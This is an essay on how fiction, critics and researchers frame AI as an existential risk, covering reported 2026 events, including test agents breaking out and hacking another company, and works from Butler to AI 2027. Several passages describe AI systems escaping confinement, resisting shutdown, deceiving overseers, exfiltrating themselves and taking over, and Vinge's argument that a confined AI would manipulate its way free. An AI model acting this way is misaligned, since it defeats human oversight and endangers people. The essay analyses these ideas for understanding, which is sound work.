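# How writers, artists and critics frame AI as an existential risk, and what effect this has on the public and on policy

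## The terms, and the surge of attention in September 2026

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the idea that AI systems could cause the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world", and Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler's fiction when he suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. Novelists, film-makers and critics have returned to the prospect ever since, and many have taken sides since late 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT made the technology familiar. Whether the danger is real is a separate question from whether their stories and arguments have changed what the public fears or what governments do. People often answer the second question with more confidence than the evidence supports.

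### What the danger is supposed to be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning, which covers not only extinction but also outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A disaster from which humanity recovers does not count, however many people it kills. Speakers often blur this distinction. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complains that people in the field mean very different things by the term. He thinks complete extinction is too improbable to discuss, but that AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

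Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, so a system that outdoes every mathematician but cannot run a business does not qualify. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

Most people who fear extinction from AI expect it to kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, not out of hatred. They argue that because developers train a modern system by repeatedly rewarding good behaviour, rather than writing down its goals, it can end up with any goal that produces good behaviour during training. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this on the podcast Clearer Thinking to early humans, who ate more or less what kept them healthy. An observer might have seen a hint of a sweet tooth, perhaps when they raided a honeycomb, but the mismatch between their tastes and their health became obvious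 only once people were clever enough to create more options. A system with almost any long-range goal will do better at it if nobody switches it off and if it controls more computers, energy and money, so it has a reason to resist correction and to take resources that people need. On this view, people die if the system can also out-plan them. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* concludes that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures, even if their intentions are good.

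Critics dispute each step. The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that a superintelligent machine would care about its own survival unless somebody programmed it to. In the same Interconnects essay, Lambert accepts that AI speeds up AI research, but he expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to keep the gains well short of an explosion.

### Frames, narratives and imaginaries

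Robert Entman, an American communication scholar, set out a standard account of framing in 1993. In his account, framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent in a way that favours one reading. He said frames can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A text may do only some of these, and a single sentence can do several. Framing is different from lying, because two people can agree on every fact of a case and still frame it differently. Critics can show that somebody has framed a risk without showing that the risk is imaginary.

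An AI narrative is a story, fictional or not, about what intelligent machines are and will do. It has characters and a sequence of events, which a frame does not need. One story can be framed in several ways. For example, a viewer of the *Terminator* films may blame the machine or the company that built it.

The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use "sociotechnical imaginary" to mean a picture of the future that a community shares, institutions support and people act out in public. A film on its own is not an imaginary, but national supremacy through AI could be one, because governments back it with money and law. President Trump drew on that picture when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports.

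### Public attention from 2014 to the summer of 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to general readers, and by 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates were voicing concern. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In Entman's terms, the statement contains a problem and the beginnings of a remedy but no cause and nobody to blame, which presumably helped people with very different views to sign it.

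Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to Adler's review, the two think people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they solved flight, but that the first serious error with superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Their institute, MIRI, calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development.

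In 2026, people who gave such warnings could cite actual events. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the industry asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to an AFP report carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026); other reports give the number of signatures as 1,100 or 1,300. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. On 6 September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

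### September 2026

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* clarifies that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to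 the pressure on it, rather than fake, and that he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

The episode differed from earlier resignations because Anthropic employees responded to it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, though he rated the risk from existing models as low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

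Hubinger's figure is a judgement about an unprecedented event, and The Next Web is right that such numbers are not measurements. But the figure is not an outlier. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is still more alarming, because it covers only ten years and the survey questions set no such limit.

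By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). X counts repeat views, so this is not the number of readers, but earlier warnings drew far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The technology site Gizmodo said it was "gobsmacked" at the reaction to what it considered old news.

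Commentators have offered several explanations for the surge, but nobody has tested them against each other. Lichtenberg mainly points to timing, since opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year and the warning reached people who already had a grievance against the industry. He also cites the "availability cascade" of the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. In Interconnects, Lambert stresses that "fear sells" and that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal*, though he sees this as opportunism, not conspiracy. The philosopher Sasha Mudd's argument in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* is in some tension with Lambert's. She draws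 on Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about the gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine, and argues that losing control of a superintelligence is so abstract that people can discuss it while picturing almost nothing. If she is right, stories can help people imagine that loss in a way that estimates and probabilities cannot.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and asked other companies to do the same, but he said democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China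 allowed. His most quoted scenario was a swarm of AI agents that could take over the internet within six to twelve months and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). That would be a catastrophe but not an existential one in the sense defined above, though much of the week's coverage called both "doom".

*Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump had already been asked, on 10 September, whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said "No, I don't have any", and that his worry was losing to China. After Amodei's essay, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject and predicted that AI would do "more good than bad", a phrase that Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, used in a headline.

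### One resignation, three frames

Coxon's departure is a convenient example because people framed the same few facts in at least three ways. The table lists Entman's four functions for each framing.

| | Runaway machine | Reckless companies | Industry advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI systems may escape human control and kill everyone | Private companies are taking risks with everybody's lives | Companies are misleading the public about how powerful their products are |
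| Cause | Systems improve themselves, and nobody knows how to fix their goals | Commercial pressure, and fear that a less careful rival will get there first | Awe attracts investors, and strict rules shut out smaller competitors |
| Moral judgement | No villain is needed; the fault lies in building what nobody can control | The companies know the danger and carry on, which is irresponsible | The warnings are self-serving, whatever an individual employee believes |
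| Remedy | Slow down or stop everywhere, by international agreement | Regulate the companies, let outsiders inspect them, and urge staff to speak up | Discount the warning, and keep the companies from writing their own rules |

Coxon himself used the frame of the runaway machine. He warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*) and told Fox News that the technology was "basically out of science fiction", in a clip that The Daily Wire reproduced in a commentary against "AI hysteria". His charge of gambling belongs to the frame of reckless companies. The two frames call for different remedies. Replacing careless companies with careful ones would satisfy someone who blames reckless companies, but it would not remove the danger of a runaway machine.

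He tried to preempt the charge that his warning was advertising, writing "This is not a marketing stunt." He had some evidence for this, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), although he still held equity in OpenAI. But his finances are evidence only about his own motives. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and even an honest warning from an employee can make a product sound powerful.

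The suspicion became more plausible once the company heads joined in. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise their appeal would look like "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their advantage. Altman said he would put off OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are advertising. NPR reported Sacks as saying that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. That would make the caution self-interested, but it also means accepting that the products may be dangerous.

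Trump's answer amounts to a fourth frame, in which the problem is defeat by China, the cause is hesitation at home, and the remedy is to keep developing AI with some guardrails. He said the warnings were exaggerated, but he spent most of his reply on the danger of losing to China.

### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether stories and warnings have any effect. Novels, films and essays show which dangers their makers describe and how they frame them, but not what audiences took away. Testimony, as when a researcher or a minister credits a film, records influence as that person remembers it or wishes to present it. Collective action, such as an open letter, a strike or a union contract, shows what people will sign or bargain for, but seldom why each of them did so, and the people who sign are not a representative sample of any wider group. Surveys can establish how many people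 fear AI and who they are, but if people who watch more science fiction fear AI more, a single survey cannot show whether the films came first. Survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts or films to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, can isolate a cause, but they usually measure opinions stated a few minutes later. Policy records can prove that an official cited a story, but rarely whether the official would have acted differently without it.

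## What the stories show: machine catastrophe in fiction since 1863

In the best-known fiction about dangerous machines, people lose control in several ways besides the one plot the genre is known for, in which robots rise up and kill their makers. Often the machines are doing what somebody told them to do. The differences matter because a safeguard meant to stop a machine from disobeying may be useless when the machine is following instructions.

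### Succession and revolt

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he first published an anonymous dialogue for and against the theory in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing much faster than plants or animals. People take the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that serve them best. Although the machines in the letter have no desires, people themselves are "daily giving them greater power" and become the inferior race as a result.

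Butler expects the machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines need humans to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. He recognises that this need protects people only until machines can reproduce unaided, and says machinery is already "employed in begetting machinery". Permanent domestication would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even though Butler's machines kill nobody. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a nation acts on this advice and destroys all machinery less than 271 years old.

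The revolt plot owes most to the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot". His Robots are living workers that a factory assembles from an artificial organic substance. By the second act, armies have bought them by the thousand, and Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. Women have stopped having children. An essay also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* connects this sterility with a civilisation whose drive towards order and mechanisation has made people superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more soldiers and manufacturers want more workers. The scientist Dr Gall explains that nobody dares to propose stopping production altogether because people "would stone him to death".

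When news of a Robot uprising first arrives, Domin, the factory's director, thinks it has failed. He plans to build a factory in every country, each making Robots of a different colour and language, so that the Robots will hate one another and humanity will be safe. Then a handbill arrives in which the Robots order their fellow Robots to kill all mankind, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

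Čapek's besieged managers argue about who is to blame, and between them they cover most of the positions that people took in September 2026. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone who worked for profit and progress. Gall blames himself because he secretly made some Robots more irritable. Helena, Domin's wife, says he did it at her request, because she hoped that more human Robots would hate people less. Busman, the accountant, calculates that Gall altered only one Robot in a million, too few to matter. He blames the number of Robots, which he says the management never controlled: "It's the demand that controls the output." Čapek does not choose between these explanations, but his Robots do hate people, and their leader, Radius, is a villain with a human ambition. He tells Helena that he wants "to be master over people".

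### The Frankenstein complex and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist, began writing robot stories in 1939 because he was tired of this plot. He called it a "dull hundred-times-told tale", and he gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the unreasoning fear of robots that he thought it fed. He rejected the moral that some knowledge is better left alone, which he considered a retreat from being human. He also saw no reason why engineers who could build a robot would forget to give it safeguards, like the hilts on knives and the banisters on stairs. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, he attributed the fear to ignorance and superstition, with the self-interest of the rich and powerful behind it.

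The name "Frankenstein complex" is a little unfair to Mary Shelley. In her 1818 novel, the creature turns violent only after its maker has run away from it and everyone else has rejected it. Victor Frankenstein fails in his responsibility to the creature, and the evil brain and the rampage come from the films. Troynovant also points out that the creatures in both *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* are manufactured living things, not machines. Asimov was also not the first to write a sympathetic robot. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) describes Eando Binder's stories about a robot called Adam Link, which began in 1939. The first was called "I, Robot", a title that Asimov's publisher later reused against his wishes.

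Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in his story "Runaround" (1942), according to Roger Clarke. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and Robots* (2026) describes them as ethical principles in each robot's foundational programming. Because obedience ranks above self-protection, a robot ordered to shut down may not resist in order to save itself.

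Asimov wrote stories in which the Laws had unexpected results. In "Runaround" a man on Mercury casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. The robot's makers have strengthened the Third Law to protect their investment, and the order was weak, so at a certain distance from the pool obedience and self-preservation balance exactly. The robot circles the pool, babbling, while the men who need the selenium face death. One of them breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, because the First Law then compels the robot to save him. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them, because humanity as a whole is better off under their management. Asimov's heroine thinks this may be wonderful, but a reader who values self-government could see it as a catastrophe.

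### Machines that serve too well

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. Its machines follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which is very close to Asimov's First and Second Laws. According to the encyclopedia article *With Folded Hands*, Williamson had the atomic bomb in mind and worried that inventions made "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run.

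The humanoids in the story take over through business. They are small black machines controlled by a single distant brain, and they open a shop in an American-style town and offer free trials. Underhill, who sells robots, loses his customers within a day. His bank refuses him further credit, and a humanoid invites him to sign over his property in exchange for total service. The machines already run the trucking company and help the police. They then set no limit on protecting people from harm. They ban driving, take away kitchen knives and sewing needles, and confiscate novels because the characters are unhappy. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as her new teachers. If people remain miserable, the humanoids make them happy by operating on their brains.

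Underhill's lodger, Sledge, is revealed as the inventor of the humanoids. He built them after his discoveries had destroyed a planet in war. He designed their central brain so that nobody could tamper with the Prime Directive, because politicians and soldiers wanted machines for their own schemes. When he saw the result and tried to change it, the brain treated him like anyone else trying to tamper. He had also exempted himself from interference, but the machines rank that exemption below the directive. At the end he aims a weapon at the brain from a hundred light-years away, and it has no effect. The humanoids had known about the weapon throughout and let him finish it because they could use the technology. Williamson writes that a humanoid explains this with "no malice or anger". After surgeons remove a "tumour" from Sledge's head, he no longer believes that he invented anything.

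Sledge faces a real design problem, and Williamson states it more clearly than many later writers. A designer who makes a system's goals hard to alter, to protect them from thieves and tyrants, also makes his own mistakes hard to correct. Asimov's Laws would not solve this, because the robots in this story already obey them.

E. M. Forster imagined comfort as a danger in "The Machine Stops", published in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. People live alone in underground cells, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. Over generations they lose the strength to live without it and begin to worship it, and no one understands it as a whole any longer. When faults appear, people complain to a committee, then get used to the bad music and the stinking bathwater. Finally the Machine fails and the people in the cells die, although others have survived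 on the surface. In the blog post *Nov. 1, 1909*, an American teacher who has used the story in class calls its message "a little heavy-handed" but its world "eerily familiar".

The disaster in Forster's story doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. It happens because the people are incompetent, which is much closer to Butler's fear of dependence than to fears of superintelligence. Spare parts and a few trained engineers might have prevented it, but better alignment would not have.

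### Conflicting orders and automated war

HAL 9000, the computer aboard the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault that the crew cannot find. Two astronauts discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips. He kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and the survivor, Bowman, shuts him down. The film does not explain why HAL made the first error. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in 2001* traces the usual explanation to the sequel and to early drafts of the script, in which the authorities on Earth tell HAL to hide the mission's real purpose from the crew. On that reading, the order conflicts with his basic programming and he gradually breaks down. In support, The Take notes that HAL misdiagnoses the fault immediately after asking Bowman whether the secrecy troubles him.

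HAL's killings are easier to explain than his error. He tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let the astronauts endanger it, which gives him a reason to prevent his own disconnection. A computer with the same priorities might have killed them even if it was working properly.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain so that no enemy or panicking president can interfere. Like Sledge, the designers have protected the machine against everyone, including themselves. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the link is restored. Colossus's makers try to disarm it in secret, but it watches them and retaliates. It then announces that it will end war, as it was built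 to do, and offers people a choice between peace under its rule and death.

*The Terminator* (1984) is the work that critics of such stories usually have in mind. Skynet, an American defence network, decides in an instant to exterminate humanity, starts a nuclear war, and then spends decades fighting the survivors with metal soldiers. The first film gives it little motive except that it sees all people as a threat. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, so it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. The most ridiculed of these plots therefore includes one of the things that risk researchers worry about, a machine that attacks to avoid being switched off, although the red-eyed skeletons are much easier to remember.

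### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then at a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, tried to classify the hopes and fears people express about intelligent machines. Their *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) draws on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. Most are Western, and most date from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Besides novels, films and television, they discuss Ray Kurzweil's predictions of extended life, a White House report and the manifesto of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. They find four hopes, each of which turns into a matching fear if people lose control.

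| Hope | Matching fear | A work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Greg Egan, "Learning to Be Me" (1990): a device in the skull learns to imitate the brain and then replaces it |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *R.U.R.*: Robots do all the work and human births stop |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man loves his operating system, which loves 641 other people |
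| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | *Colossus*: a weapon against the Soviet Union takes command of both sides |

The pairing explains why so many of these stories begin with a sales pitch. Williamson's humanoids and Domin's Robots are both offered as a way to free people from drudgery, and both do. The pairing also shows that uprising is only one of the four fears, although Cave and Dihal consider it the most potent in an earlier essay, which survives online as Brewminate's *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines*. They trace the fear of uprising from *R.U.R.* through HAL and Skynet to *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines farm human beings.

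Some works do not fit the scheme. In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a supercomputer to plan its wars. The machine finds strategy uninteresting, lectures visiting scientists on the limits of the human mind, and one day stops speaking. The military hopes for dominance, but no uprising follows. A larger problem is that the uprising category combines a motive, turning against humans, with an outcome, the end of human control. A system that killed everyone while pursuing some unrelated goal would produce the outcome without the motive, yet a scheme with only four fears has to put it in the same category as the Terminator.

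### Japan, China and the Soviet Union

Scholars and journalists often contrast a fearful West with a Japan that loves robots, usually starting with Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952. A scientist builds a robot to replace his dead son, then sells it to a circus because it does not grow. Like Frankenstein, he abandons his creation, but the robot becomes a loyal defender of humans and robots in a series where robots suffer more injustice than they commit.

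But Tezuka also wrote a bleak machine catastrophe. The *Future* volume of his comic *Phoenix* (1967–68) is set in 3404, when the remaining humans live in a handful of underground cities and computers make the decisions. Two of the computers disagree about the fate of one fugitive. Each is certain of its calculation, neither city's leaders think of overruling their machine, and the resulting war destroys all the cities. The machines have no grievance against humanity. In Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), a cycle of linked stories, computers on the telephone network collect everyone's secrets and use them to keep people calm and obedient, and most people barely notice.

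Liu Cixin, later famous for *The Three-Body Problem*, wrote *China 2185* in 1989, and it circulated online without a publisher. Few older stories take the speed of computers so seriously. A young man copies the brains of several dead people, including Mao Zedong, into a computer. One of the others, an ordinary old man, multiplies into a digital nation that lives through centuries of history in a couple of hours, and the government ends the crisis by cutting the power.

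The Chinese blockbuster *The Wandering Earth* (2019), based on another Liu story, features a computer more like HAL, called MOSS. It controls a space station that is escorting the Earth out of the solar system. When the planet seems doomed, MOSS follows its instructions by abandoning the billions on the surface and leaving with a store of embryos and seeds. In the 2023 prequel, it has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. Williamson's machines make the same kind of error in trying to keep people safe.

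The Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974) is even closer to Williamson. Robots on a distant planet try to make their creators happy and remove whatever stands in the way, including the urge to have children, so the population dies out. These works show that the servant who follows a good instruction to a terrible end also appears outside English-language fiction, though they don't establish a Japanese, Chinese or Russian national attitude.

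### Malice and a long war, or indifference and speed

Many people who think AI could kill everyone dislike the films supposed to illustrate their view. The machine they fear is indifferent to people. As Stephen Hawking put it in 2015, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." They also doubt that such a machine would wage open war, because a system able to defeat humanity would have no reason to reveal itself before it could win, and an engineered disease would serve it better than robots with guns. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has himself warned of extinction, has complained that the *Terminator* films do not fit how AI systems are built.

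Film-makers have practical reasons for depicting AI catastrophe as a war. An indifferent machine gives an actor little to play, a sudden human defeat ends the story too early, and studios like the humans to win. Nick Bostrom uses the term "good story bias" for the resulting distortion, in which people judge a future likely because it would make a good plot. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of workshops with Cave, Dihal and others, says that the public typically imagines AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence, and attributes this to hundreds of years of stories. A language model has no body to photograph, so newspapers have often illustrated reports on it with a metal skull.

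The older works vary in how closely they anticipate the researchers' argument. Williamson comes closest on motive. His humanoids bear nobody ill will, resist correction because it would defeat their goal, and hide what they know until it is safe to act. But his humans live on as pampered invalids, whereas the researchers expect a misaligned system to have no such interest in keeping people alive. Colossus resists correction for the same reason as the humanoids and takes over within days. HAL and the Skynet of *Terminator 2* both kill to avoid being switched off, but HAL is far less capable than the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and is outwitted by one man with a screwdriver.

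*R.U.R.* anticipates the economics of AI better than it anticipates the machines. Its Robots hate people and make speeches, but the competition that stops anyone from limiting production closely resembles the race that Jacob Coxon described on leaving Anthropic. Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) takes machine hatred to an extreme. In it, a military computer has killed all but five people and keeps those five alive to torture them. A researcher who expects AI to be indifferent to people would think the story overestimates how much a machine would care about them.

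A rapid gain in ability is the rarest element in these stories. Butler imagines change over ages, and Forster's decline takes generations. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good advised Kubrick on *2001*, yet HAL never improves himself. Even after Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the subject, films mostly showed a sudden awakening and left out the gradual, then rapid, gain in ability that is supposed to make it dangerous.

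### Researchers who write stories

Some researchers have responded by writing the stories themselves. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published in April 2025 with the writer Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses each AI system to build the next. Chinese spies steal one of the models. Staff then find evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it.

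The scenario splits at that point. In one ending, the committee continues because it fears China. The American and Chinese systems strike a deal while people enjoy the new wealth, and in 2030 the systems release biological weapons and kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, but a very small group of people gains enormous power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they do not recommend the second course either.

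Yudkowsky and Soares put a shorter story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, working overnight on unsolved mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form its makers cannot read and concludes it will do better free of them. It gets copies of itself out of the company and acquires money and human helpers. Later it spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer, and the frightened survivors give AI more computers and robots in the hope of a cure. Both scenarios resemble Williamson more than *The Terminator*, because the machines take over by being useful and most people are glad of the help for a long time.

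A story has an advantage over an essay. An author who has to describe events month by month cannot rely on a phrase like "loss of control", and a sceptic can point to the month when events stop being believable. *AI 2027* makes such criticism easier by including research supplements on computing power, security and the pace of progress. Its authors also ran about 25 role-playing exercises to see how people in the main positions might behave.

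The same detail can mislead, because each added event makes a story less likely to come true as written, yet readers tend to find it more likely. If a plot needs ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole plot has a chance of about 35 per cent. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, though its scenario could not be more probable than the first group's.

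Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they do not claim to predict Sable's particular moves, just as someone can expect to lose to a chess program without knowing how it will win. They think nearly all routes lead to the same end. That position is coherent, but it means the story only illustrates the ending, and the argument for it has to come from the other chapters. *AI 2027* depends more on its details, and its weakness is its title. Its authors regarded 2027 as the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and a title with one date cannot easily express a spread of dates. In both works, the writers also decide whether the machine's plan succeeds, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with Sable's virus.

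### What readers make of them

Cave and Dihal argue that perceptions of AI "can influence how it is developed, deployed and regulated", even when they are far from the reality of the technology. That may well be right, but a survey of 300 works cannot establish it. A later UK survey, built on the same eight hopes and fears, asked members of the public which of them they shared. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) suggests that the influence could run in either direction. Apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful systems, but they also let people reason about a scenario, which may lead them to dismiss an unfounded fear or take an odd one seriously.

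Authors have found it hard to control what readers take from their stories. When *Erewhon* came out, some reviewers read the chapters on machines as an attempt to ridicule Darwin. Butler, who admired Darwin at the time, denied this in the preface to the second edition. Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) is about a telephone network that becomes conscious, seizes control of military systems and cannot be shut down. Tim Berners-Lee has named it as one of his inspirations for the World Wide Web.

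## What science-fiction writers say about the danger

Science-fiction writers disagree about whether real AI threatens humanity. Some have warned that it does, while others think the fear of AI is really a fear of capitalism, or that technologists have misread science fiction. Few claim any special gift for prediction, so their views on AI are only as good as their arguments. The British novelist Charles Stross writes in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* (Scientific American, 2023) that writers like him work to amuse an audience and earn a living, and that any foresight is "strictly coincidental".

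### Vinge's argument for the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught at San Diego State University, made the best-known case for alarm. In an essay he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity, because people's existing models of the world would stop working at that point. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who writes the newsletter Programmable Mutter, traces both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI to the essay.

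In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades would lead to a superhuman intelligence. A single machine might become intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, or people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

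Vinge then argues that progress would speed up abruptly. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence could do this faster still, and could use that speed to design a more intelligent successor. Vinge credits this idea to I. J. Good but thinks Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence. Good hoped the first such machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it, but Vinge argues that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

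Vinge's essay is most forceful on precautions, which he expects to fail. He thinks laws against such machines wouldn't work, because every advance in automation brings so large an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He also thinks confinement would fail, and compares the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thinks built-in rules like Asimov's, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted one.

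If every precaution fails, people's fate depends on what the machines want from them. Vinge lists extinction as one possibility but suggests it may not be the most frightening. He points to the ways people treat animals, and imagines minds of roughly human ability serving as components in larger ones, each so devoted to its task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital.

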